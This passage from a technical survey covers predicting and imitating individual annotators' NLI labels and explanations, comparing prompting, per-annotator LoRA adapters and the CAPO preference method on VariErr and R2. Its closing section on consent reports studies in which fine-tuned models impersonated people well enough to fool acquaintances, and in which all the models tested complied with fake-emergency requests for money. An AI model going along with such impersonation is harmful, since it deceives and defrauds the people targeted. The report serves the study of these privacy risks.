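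Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The first kind contains only an annotator number and an instruction to follow that person's habits, which the model cannot know. The second adds a profile of the person, which the same model wrote by summarising 50 of their judgements. The third contains 50 judgements instead of the profile, and the fourth contains both.

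| Prompt | VariErr accuracy, Qwen3-4B | VariErr accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B | R2 average miss, Qwen3-4B | R2 average miss, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator number only | 47.2% | 31.5% | 2.45 | 3.19 |
| Profile | 49.2% | 33.8% | 2.48 | 4.19 |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 38.0% | 1.70 | 3.33 |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 41.2% | 1.67 | 3.39 |

Even with the best prompt, Qwen3-4B barely beats always answering neutral (about 52%), and Llama-3.2-3B is well below that with all four.

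Profiles alone helped little on VariErr, and on R2 they made Llama's predictions a point worse. One reason may be that much of their content isn't specific to any one annotator. According to Llama's profile, annotator 0 answers neutral when the context is unclear, which is close to the label's definition. Llama also wrote that annotator 0 may overlook tone and context, but its advice for imitating the annotator was to take both into account where possible. Qwen's profiles of annotators 0 and 1 both describe someone who defaults to neutral and rejects indirect inferences. The profiles may be accurate, since these two annotators use the labels in similar proportions, but they give the model little reason to answer differently for each.

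Work on other kinds of personalisation also favours examples. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), the strongest training-free baseline put the user's most relevant past items into the prompt verbatim.

More examples did not steadily help. These are Qwen3-4B's accuracies on VariErr, in percent, when the prompt or the profile drew on different numbers of judgements:

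| Judgements used | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 46 | 53 | 46 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 57 | 54 |
| Profile | 55 | 54 | 54 | 52 | 53 | 51 | 56 | 49 |
| Both | 56 | 54 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 56 | 58 | 55 |

Each figure has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, so many of the differences are probably noise. Still, a profile based on three judgements (the first column) worked at least as well as one based on 50. Nobody can learn much about a person's habits from three judgements, so the profile must be helping in some other way, perhaps by making the model more cautious about answering "entailment".

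### Larger models

Chen and colleagues ran three of the four prompts on two much larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B, without training either.

| Prompt | VariErr accuracy, Llama-3.1-70B | VariErr accuracy, Qwen3-235B | R2 average miss, Llama-3.1-70B | R2 average miss, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator number only | 49.5% | 53.3% | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| 50 examples | 59.8% | 63.5% | 1.65 | 1.48 |
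| Profile and 50 examples | 61.0% | 65.5% | 1.69 | 1.42 |

Given a profile and examples, Qwen3-235B predicts more VariErr labels correctly than the best small model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, which reached 63.8%. The difference is only seven of 400 judgements, so it's safer to call this a tie.

Some of the improvement over Qwen3-4B clearly has nothing to do with knowing the annotators. Given only an annotator's number, the larger model is right 6 points more often, because it is better at inference or closer to these annotators' general idea of the labels. The profile and examples then add 12 points for the larger model and 7 for the smaller one. The larger gain could come from learning more about the individual annotator. But all four annotators favour neutral, often because the premise doesn't mention something. Any annotator's examples would show this, and a larger model may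 be better at noticing it.

Two results suggest that much of the gain on VariErr is of this shared kind. Chen and colleagues also trained one small model on all four annotators together, and it reached 63.2% even though its outputs for different annotators were hard to tell apart. And when another language model matched each of Qwen3-235B's answers to one of the four human annotations of the same item, it picked the intended annotator only 28% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

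Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found a pattern that also fits this explanation. They tested 15 other prediction methods on 46 datasets, and the methods did better on people who tended to agree with others. That is what we would expect if such methods mostly predict the common answer. People who had annotated more items were not significantly easier to predict. (The researchers had also tried prompting language models directly, but dropped it because it was expensive and early trials showed no gain.)

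On R2, however, we can show that the models use the person's history. Suppose a model gives the same score p for everyone. If two annotators gave scores a and b, its errors for them add up to at least the gap between their scores:

|p − a| + |p − b| ≥ |a − b|

The two R2 annotators who are furthest apart differ by 4.17 points on average, and the other two by at least 1.52. If a model doesn't take into account who is answering, its errors for the four must therefore total at least 5.69 on average, or 1.42 per annotator, even if it is given all four scores in advance. Qwen3-235B's average error was 1.42, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's was 1.2 without added training. The limit applies to the full dataset and could be a little lower on a small test set, but no realistic model would get this close to it without using the differences between annotators.

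The same argument doesn't work for VariErr, where none of these prompts comes close to the 72% or more that an ideal identity-blind model would reach.

### The same prompt with someone else's history

A direct test for VariErr is to replace the past judgements in the prompt for one annotator, Cleo, with another annotator's and leave the rest unchanged. If the model predicts Cleo's labels equally well, the examples were helping it do the task in general rather than predict how Cleo in particular labels.

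In most personalisation research, such a swap also changes the topic. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the change of topic matters. Its system sorts a user's news articles into 15 categories. A small trained network condenses six items from the user's history into eight vectors, and a language model with fixed weights receives these along with the new article.

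| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A random other user's | 69.2% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| Other users' articles, matched for category and content | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

Swapping in a random user's history lowers the score by 10 points, but most of that loss disappears when the replacement covers similar topics, and with the closest match it is only 0.9 points. The 10-point loss is therefore not strong evidence of personalisation. For users outside the training data, a user's own history scored 0.65 points higher than a similar user's, which could be chance. The histories ranked in the same order when the researchers put them into an ordinary prompt without any training.

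This makes simpler swaps hard to interpret. *PRIME* (2025) reports that every measure fell when the researchers replaced a user's profile and adapter with someone else's, and treats this as evidence that the system captures the individual. Some of the fall could be due to a change in topic. *Less Is Personal* (2026) includes a stricter control, replacing one of a user's records with another person's record of similar content.

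VariErr and R2 avoid the topic problem because the same four people judged the same items. A researcher can keep all the sentences in the prompt and change only the labels and explanations. In the constructed prompt, Ana's answer to the bicycle item might become entailment, with the explanation that "in summer" normally means the whole summer. If the model then predicts entailment for the new item instead of neutral, the history must have caused the change.

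The test should run in both directions, because some histories may be more instructive and some people easier to predict. Suppose Cleo's history gives 64% accuracy on Cleo's labels and 60% on Ana's, while Ana's history gives 66% on Ana's labels and 62% on Cleo's. Using the right person's history then gains 2 points for Cleo and 6 for Ana, or 4 on average. If the right person's history gained nothing over the other person's, the whole improvement over a prompt without examples would come from learning the task.

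The annotator number carries no information for a model without added training, so predicting Cleo's labels from Ana's history is nearly the same as predicting Ana's labels and scoring them against Cleo's. Chen and colleagues' existing predictions would therefore be enough for a rough version of the test. A better version would use the same example items for every annotator and test on all 500 items, leaving each item out of the prompt used to predict its label. Testing on all 500 is possible because prompting needs no training set, and it would roughly halve the standard error, which matters because the effect of a swap may be small.

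Nobody appears to have published this test on VariErr or R2, or any results on either from the leading models of late 2026. All the models in these prompting experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may well predict VariErr labels more accurately, but without the swap it would be unclear whether the improvement came from modelling the individual annotators better.

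## Training a language model to reproduce labels and explanations

A prompted model's only information about an annotator is what the prompt contains. Chen and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to generate the label and explanation a particular annotator would give for a new item. They first used ordinary fine-tuning on that annotator's annotations. They then applied a new method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), which trains the model to prefer that annotator's response to another annotator's response on the same item.

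### One adapter per annotator

The researchers trained a separate adapter for each annotator using LoRA, a common method that keeps the model's weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two much thinner, trainable matrices. They trained each VariErr adapter on 251 to 282 judgements and each R2 adapter on 300. The prompt doesn't contain an annotator number, because the choice of adapter determines whom the model imitates.

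The loss for annotator a is

L_SFT(a) = −Σ_i log π_a(z_ia | x_i)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. x_i is item i together with the instructions, and z_ia is annotator a's response to it, which is a label or score y_ia followed by an explanation e_ia. π_a(z | x) is the probability that the model with a's adapter outputs exactly the text z given x. The sum covers the training items that a judged.

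Because the label comes first, the log-probability of a response has two parts:

log π_a(z | x) = log π_a(y | x) + log π_a(e | x, y)

The explanation usually adds much more to the loss than the label does. Explanations in VariErr average about 14 words. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.5 and each word of a 14-word explanation a probability of 0.3, the label adds 0.69 to the loss and the explanation adds 16.9. About 4% of the loss comes from the label, so the model mostly learns how a person words explanations.

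### Preferring one annotator's response to another's

CAPO continues from the fine-tuned adapter and keeps a frozen copy of it as a reference. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The reward of a response z is the change in its log-probability since CAPO began:

r_a(z; x) = log π_a(z | x) − log π_ref(z | x)

π_ref is the frozen copy. The loss for one pair is

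L_CAPO = −log σ(β [r_a(z⁺; x) − r_a(z⁻; x)])

z⁺ is the target annotator's response to item x, and z⁻ is another annotator's response to the same item. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss reacts to the gap between the two rewards.

Suppose Cleo is the target, and both she and Dan answered neutral for "yeah i can believe that". Cleo wrote that believing something is less than agreeing with it, and Dan wrote that "that" is unclear. At the start of CAPO, the log-probabilities are −30 for Cleo's response and −31 for Dan's. Both rewards are 0, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Later the log-probabilities are −29.2 and −32.2. The rewards are now 0.8 and −1.2, so the gap is 2 and the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 2) = 0.598. The odds of Cleo's response over Dan's are now e², or about 7.4, times what they were at the start.

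The loss depends only on the gap. If the log-probabilities had fallen to −31 and −34, the gap would also be 2, even though the model would be less likely to write what Cleo wrote. CAPO can therefore make the model more distinctive without making it more accurate.

Most personal data contain no natural rejected response z⁻. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) explains that a user's history contains the user's own texts but nothing the user would not have written, so the rejected responses have to come from a language model. In VariErr and R2, they come from the other three annotators.

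Other people's texts don't always help, though. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, trained models to write book reviews in a user's style. With other users' real reviews as the rejected responses, plain DPO did worse than per-user fine-tuning on two measures of word overlap (0.360 against 0.365 and 0.152 against 0.178) and better on a third (0.323 against 0.290). With machine-written reviews as the rejected responses, it did worse on all three. These results give little reason to expect large gains, but they don't refute CAPO, because word overlap with a single review is a poor test of style.

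### Which pairs to use

In VariErr, Chen and colleagues paired only responses with the same label. If a pair contained a neutral answer from Cleo and an entailment answer from Ana, the model could lower the loss by giving neutral a higher probability, without learning how Cleo reasons. When both labels are the same, the term log π_a(y | x) appears in both rewards and cancels, leaving only the explanations. CAPO can then affect the labels only indirectly, through weights that also affect the explanations.

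Exact score matches are too rare in R2. Of the 3,600 possible training pairs, 992 have the same score and 1,874 have scores at most one point apart. The researchers therefore allowed a one-point difference. After they gave each annotator the same number of pairs, there were 1,476 pairs for R2 and 1,700 for VariErr. The model can satisfy some R2 pairs partly by shifting its scores.

CAPO trains the adapters only lightly. It makes one pass through the pairs, or about 53 updates per VariErr annotator, at a twentieth of the learning rate used for fine-tuning.

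### Measuring imitation

Label accuracy doesn't account for explanations, and a generated explanation scores well against the annotator's own mostly by mentioning the same parts of the sentences. Chen and colleagues therefore added four measures of whether the output resembles that of the right annotator.

Group-classifier confidence is the average probability that a classifier trained on human annotations gives to the intended annotator, out of four. It builds on their finding that human annotators can be identified much more reliably from averages over many judgements than from single judgements. They turn each generated label and explanation into a vector, remove the component in the direction of the item's sentences, and give the classifier the average vector of 20 outputs for the same annotator.

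The imitation score puts this confidence on a scale from no imitation to human level:

score = [C_a(M_a) − C_a(M_¬a)] / [C_a(H_a) − C_a(M_¬a)]

C_a is the classifier's probability for annotator a. M_a is the set of outputs a method generates for a, M_¬a is the set it generates for the other annotators, and H_a is what annotator a wrote. If C_a is 0.85 for M_a, 0.05 for M_¬a and 0.95 for H_a, the score is (0.85 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.89. A method that writes the same thing for everyone scores 0, and one whose outputs the classifier recognises more easily than the annotator's own writing scores above 1.

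Feature divergence compares the 20 simple features of explanations, such as length and the use of "might", between human and generated text. For each feature it calculates

D = Σ_b p(b) log [p(b) / q(b)]

where p(b) and q(b) are the shares of human and generated explanations whose value falls in range b. It then averages D over the features, and lower is better. If 60% of human explanations contain a negation and only 40% of the generated ones do, D is 0.081 for that feature.

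Finally, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, acts as a judge. It receives one generated response and the four human responses to the same item in shuffled order, and picks the human response most like the generated one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

### Results of fine-tuning and CAPO

The tables show three ways of training: one adapter for all four annotators, with the annotator's number in the prompt; a separate adapter for each annotator; and separate adapters followed by CAPO.

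| VariErr | Label accuracy | Feature divergence | Classifier confidence | Imitation score | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shared | 63.2% | 0.280 | 0.312 | 0.308 | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, separate | 63.8% | 0.084 | 0.845 | 0.859 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, CAPO | 62.7% | 0.081 | 0.867 | 0.888 | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, shared | 57.5% | 0.372 | 0.256 | 0.048 | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, separate | 51.2% | 0.113 | 0.909 | 0.946 | 28.2% |
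| Llama-3.2-3B, CAPO | 51.2% | 0.121 | 0.924 | 0.964 | 29.7% |

| R2 | Exact score | Average miss in points | Feature divergence | Classifier confidence | Imitation score | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shared | 44.3% | 1.62 | 0.220 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, separate | 45.0% | 1.48 | 0.130 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, CAPO | 45.5% | 1.49 | 0.112 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 56.0% |
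| Llama-3.2-3B, shared | 38.5% | 2.05 | 0.683 | 0.305 | 0.191 | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, separate | 45.0% | 1.54 | 0.118 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CAPO | 46.0% | 1.47 | 0.187 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 53.0% |

On VariErr, the models imitate the annotators far better with separate adapters than with prompts. The best small-model prompt reached an imitation score of 0.528, and even Qwen3-235B, which predicted VariErr labels as well as any fine-tuned model, reached only 0.566. On R2, prompting can do about as well as separate adapters. With a profile and 50 examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 0.956, slightly more than its 0.936 with separate adapters. Llama, however, scored 0.879 with its best prompt and 0.972 with separate adapters.

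CAPO adds only a little to fine-tuning. On VariErr with Qwen, it got four fewer labels right out of 400, but the judge picked the right annotator 11 more times. The imitation score rose in all four settings, by 0.018 to 0.037.

To check whether such gains depend on the particular test items, Chen and colleagues drew 100 items from the test set at random with replacement, recalculated the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the average imitation scores with 95% intervals.

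| | Separate adapters | With CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| VariErr, Qwen3-4B | 0.864 (0.795 to 0.936) | 0.893 (0.823 to 0.969) |
| VariErr, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.951 (0.887 to 1.011) | 0.969 (0.910 to 1.028) |
| R2, Qwen3-4B | 0.934 (0.902 to 0.964) | 0.973 (0.949 to 0.992) |
| R2, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.971 (0.947 to 0.991) | 0.995 (0.984 to 1.010) |

On R2, CAPO beat plain fine-tuning in about 98% of the samples (p = 0.024 for Qwen and 0.017 for Llama). On VariErr, the intervals overlap almost completely, and the gains could well be due to chance. The procedure varies only the test items, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained the adapters from a different random start.

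### Separate adapters hardly help with VariErr labels

Comparing shared with separate adapters is more informative about label prediction than comparing fine-tuning with CAPO. With Qwen, the shared adapter predicted 253 of the 400 VariErr labels correctly and the separate adapters predicted 255. With Llama, the shared adapter got 25 more right than the separate ones. Yet the shared adapter's outputs were much harder to attribute to the intended annotator, and with Llama its imitation score was close to zero.

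Almost all the gain from separate adapters on VariErr is in the explanations, as one would expect if the labels depend mostly on the item and the wording depends mostly on the person. The shared adapter also had about four times as much training data, 1,055 judgements instead of roughly 264. For predicting labels, the extra examples evidently helped at least as much as training on one person.

A model can sound almost exactly like an annotator and still predict that annotator's labels poorly. Llama's separate adapters show this most clearly. Their imitation score is 0.946, but their label accuracy is 51.2%, no better than always answering neutral would achieve on VariErr as a whole.

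Separate adapters also improve the scores on R2, reducing the average error from 1.62 to 1.48 points with Qwen and from 2.05 to 1.54 with Llama. R2's annotators use the scale so differently that training on 300 examples from one annotator predicts that person's ratings better than training on 1,200 examples from all four.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared adapter learns an average way of annotating and makes little use of the annotator's number. That fits most of the results, but a shared adapter can learn to use the number when people differ enough. Qwen's, for example, had an imitation score of 0.806 on R2. A compromise would be to train one adapter on everyone's judgements, then continue training a separate copy for each person. Each copy could learn the task from all the data and the annotator's habits from that person's judgements. The paper doesn't test this, but it seems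 a more promising way to raise label accuracy than CAPO.

### Recognisable is not the same as faithful

A model can raise its imitation score by exaggerating an annotator's habits. If an annotator writes "not clear whether" in a third of their explanations, a model that writes it every time will produce explanations that are easier to attribute to that annotator but less like the annotator's own. Chen and colleagues therefore treat scores above 1 as exaggeration, not as better imitation.

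Exaggeration seems to occur when the rules for choosing pairs are looser. The table shows the VariErr results when the researchers also allowed pairs with neighbouring labels (entailment with neutral, or neutral with contradiction), and then pairs with any labels.

| Pairs allowed | Label accuracy, Qwen | Imitation score, Qwen | Judge accuracy, Qwen | Label accuracy, Llama | Imitation score, Llama | Judge accuracy, Llama |
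|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 62.7% | 0.888 | 32.8% | 51.2% | 0.964 | 29.7% |
| Neighbouring labels too | 58.0% | 0.940 | 30.2% | 50.0% | 1.006 | 29.7% |
| Any labels | 57.5% | 0.955 | 34.3% | 51.7% | 1.008 | 31.0% |

Pairs with different labels lowered Qwen's accuracy at predicting labels by about five percentage points and made little difference to Llama's, although they show exactly where two annotators disagree and might be expected to help most. Perhaps the model learned to overstate each person's preferences. If Cleo answers neutral more often than her colleagues, most of the pairs with different labels in which she chose neutral will push the model towards neutral, even on items where she would agree with everyone else.

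R2 shows a similar pattern. Without a limit on the difference in scores, imitation scores rose to 1.002 for Qwen and 1.006 for Llama, while Llama's average error grew from 1.47 to 1.79 points.

Feature divergence can reveal some exaggeration. In the main R2 experiment with Llama, CAPO raised the imitation score from 0.972 to 0.995 but also raised feature divergence by 59%, partly because the model's use of modal words became less like the humans'. With Qwen, divergence fell on both datasets. For example, the divergence in average sentence length on VariErr dropped from 0.113 to 0.023. CAPO evidently makes outputs more distinctive in every setting, but only sometimes brings these features closer to the person's writing.

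### Checks on the classifier and the judge

The classifier used for the reported imitation scores was trained on all the human annotations, including what each annotator wrote about the test items, though not on the generated outputs. A version trained only on the training annotations still gives CAPO higher confidence than fine-tuning in all four settings, so this leak doesn't explain CAPO's lead. For Qwen on VariErr, the confidence is 0.823 with CAPO and 0.805 with fine-tuning.

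The cleaner classifier isn't quite neutral either, because Chen and colleagues used it on outputs for the development items to choose among versions of each CAPO adapter saved during training. To check the effect of this choice, they also tried the last version and the one with the lowest development loss. On VariErr, these had imitation scores at least as high, so the selection doesn't explain CAPO's good results.

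Style markers are harder to rule out. CAPO's lead over fine-tuning shrank, especially on R2, when the researchers removed what the 20 simple features could predict from the vectors, as they had done for the human annotations. CAPO's lead therefore probably comes partly from reproducing the annotators' surface habits more strongly.

The judge's scores are noisy. In three of the four settings, the version that the classifier chose and the last version have identical accuracy, word overlap, feature divergence, classifier confidence and imitation scores, so they are almost certainly the same model. But on R2 with Qwen, the judge was correct on 56.0% of one version's outputs and 53.0% of the other's. With the lower figure, CAPO's lead over fine-tuning would be about two points instead of five.

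Chen and colleagues also tested whether a candidate's position affects the judge's choice, rotating the four human responses so that the right one appeared equally often in each position. CAPO matched or beat fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons and trailed by one or two points in the other two. On VariErr with Llama, it led by an average of 4.75 points (95% interval 2.25 to 7.5). CAPO therefore probably has a small advantage, even though any single judge score is unreliable.

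### What human readers thought

Two people compared CAPO, fine-tuning and prompting on 50 VariErr items. For each item, they judged the explanation each method generated for each of the four annotators, making 200 decisions per method. They marked an explanation as making sense if it was coherent, grounded in the sentences, compatible with what the annotator wrote, and plausible in style and perspective for that annotator.

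| | CAPO | Fine-tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 45.5% | 43.5% | 27.0% |
| Second reader | 46.0% | 45.5% | 45.0% |

Both readers ranked the methods in the same order, which Chen and colleagues take as support for CAPO. But CAPO's lead over fine-tuning is only four decisions for one reader and one for the other. The readers agreed on 82.8% of all decisions, so they disagreed far too often for such a small lead to be reliable. For the second reader, even prompting was practically as good as CAPO. More than half of the explanations from every method failed the test.

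In one example of the improvement the researchers hope for, the premise is "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis is that he's dishonest. The annotator had explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest. After fine-tuning alone, the model wrote that he could be dishonest but could also be a good person, which misses the annotator's point. After CAPO, it wrote that he could be honest or dishonest. This reasoning is better, but the reader's counts suggest that such cases were not common.

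### Classifiers that pass their predictions to a writer

In their 2026 systems, Sarumi and colleagues used a classifier to predict an annotator's labels and Flan-T5, a small text-generating model, to write the explanation. They compared two ways of connecting the two models.

In the "post-hoc" version, Flan-T5 is trained on a text prompt containing the two sentences, the annotator's true labels, a description of the annotator and a learned marker for their identity. For a new item, the prompt includes the classifier's probabilities for the three labels. Flan-T5 was not trained on prompts with probabilities, which may be why one of its explanations ends by listing them.

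The "prefixed bridge" uses the classifier's internal vector, which combines the sentences with information about the annotator. A small two-layer network turns this vector into a series of vectors that go in front of the ordinary prompt. The researchers freeze the classifier and train the small network and Flan-T5 together. In principle, the bridge gives Flan-T5 more information than three probabilities can, such as which features of the sentences mattered for this annotator.

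| | Post-hoc | Prefixed bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on labels | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Annotators' answers matched exactly | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Word overlap with the annotator's explanation (ROUGE-L) | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Similarity in meaning | 51.0 | 53.4 |

The label scores are doubtful for the reasons given earlier, and neither way of writing explanations can have improved them. The half-point difference in the explanations' word overlap is negligible. The bridge's advantage in meaning is more consistent, appearing for three of the four annotators, but the test set has only 50 items and Sarumi and colleagues ran no significance tests.

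Scores differed more between annotators than between the two methods. With the bridge, word overlap was 34.1 for annotator 2 and 17.9 for annotator 4. Sarumi and colleagues suggest that annotator 2's explanations may be clearer and better grounded, and note cautiously that he is the oldest and most educated of the four. A simpler possibility is that he reuses phrases more often, which would make his wording easier to match.

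A more serious gap is that this evaluation doesn't test whether the explanations are specific to the person. All four annotators write about the same sentences, so a generic explanation could still overlap with each of theirs. Comparing the explanation generated for one annotator with the other three annotators' explanations would test this with little extra work. If the generated explanation resembled all four annotators' explanations equally, the system would have learned how people explain NLI labels in general.

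### New annotators and the cost of adding them

Chen and colleagues tested adapters only on people with hundreds of judgements. They don't know how few judgements would be enough, or at what point CAPO would start to help. At VariErr's pace of three minutes per item, the 264 judgements used for an average adapter take a person about 13 hours. By comparison, fine-tuning on a single A100 GPU took an average of 30 minutes per setting, and CAPO took another 50.

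The shared adapter is a reasonable choice for predicting VariErr-style labels from someone who has labelled only a few items, since separate adapters were hardly better even with full histories. Imitating a new person's explanations is harder. Research on other kinds of personalisation suggests two approaches.

One approach is to train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that produces the adapter. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes one that generates all the adapter's weights in one pass from a user's written profile, even for users who weren't in its training data. A newer version, in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), uses examples of a user's writing instead. Its developers found that training the hypernetwork to copy the predictions of a model with the same examples in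 its prompt helped a lot.

The other option is to share most of the adapter. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) learns a bank of 32 small components from many users. The system uses a new user's history to select some of them and the current request to adjust the mix. Training then fits eight numbers for that user, compared with 4.19 million for a private adapter in the same experiments. For 1,024 users, the private adapters would take up 8.60 GB and the shared system 151 MB.

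| Method | Sorting news articles | Tagging films |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| Hypernetwork | 80.4% | 52.1% |
| Private adapter | 80.1% | 61.9% |
| Shared components and eight numbers | 82.2% | 64.5% |

With only one item of history, the shared system sorted 80.6% of news articles correctly, compared with 79.3% for private adapters. This is encouraging for new users, but much of the apparent personalisation in news sorting comes from the topics a user writes about. That wouldn't carry over to annotators who all judge the same items.

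Both approaches also need many people to learn from, and VariErr and R2 have only four annotators each. For four annotators, separate adapters also take less space, because Sui and colleagues' system saves space only with 17 or more users.

A larger group of annotators would also affect CAPO. Chen and colleagues expect that many rejected responses would be so unlike the target annotator's that the model would learn little from them, while others would be almost identical and would teach it to avoid good wording. They suggest choosing rejected responses that are moderately similar to the target's, but haven't tried it.

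### Consent and impersonation

A model that writes in someone's style could be used to deceive people who know that person. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez et al., 2025) tested this with 114 participants and models of 12 people they knew. After three minutes of chat, participants believed they were talking to the real person 44% of the time with the best model and 71% of the time with the actual person. The best model was a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters and a memory of the person's past. Training cost less than $5, and a version trained on 500 examples did about as well as the best prompted model. All the models the researchers tested complied with requests to pose as the person in an invented emergency and ask for money.

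Five hundred examples is only about twice what each VariErr adapter was trained on. But Shi and colleagues used private messages, which show how someone talks to friends and what has happened to them. An annotator's one-sentence remarks on whether a hypothesis follows reveal far less, so an adapter trained on them would imitate that person poorly in conversation.

Identification is a more realistic concern. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that language-model agents re-identified participants in interviews whose publisher had removed identifying details. The risk is much smaller for plain labels. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that publishing individual medical annotations under random identifiers usually carries little risk, since the annotators are consenting professionals and the labels contain no new health information.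 VariErr falls in between. It includes free-text explanations and each annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. Because there are only four annotators, a colleague might recognise one from those personal details alone.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) mentions modelling more annotators and then combining the predictions as one way to reduce the privacy risk. This works for estimating how a group will answer, but it can't protect a person when the purpose is to reproduce that person's answers.

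The consent that Chen and colleagues ask for may be hard to establish for existing data. Agreeing to publish one's explanations, as VariErr's annotators did for a study of annotation errors, isn't obviously the same as agreeing to a model that writes new ones. Consent is also hard to withdraw fully. If Dan changes his mind, the researchers can delete his adapter, but CAPO also used his responses as the rejected examples when training Cleo's. To remove his influence, they would have to retrain the other three adapters from the fine-tuned versions, without his data.
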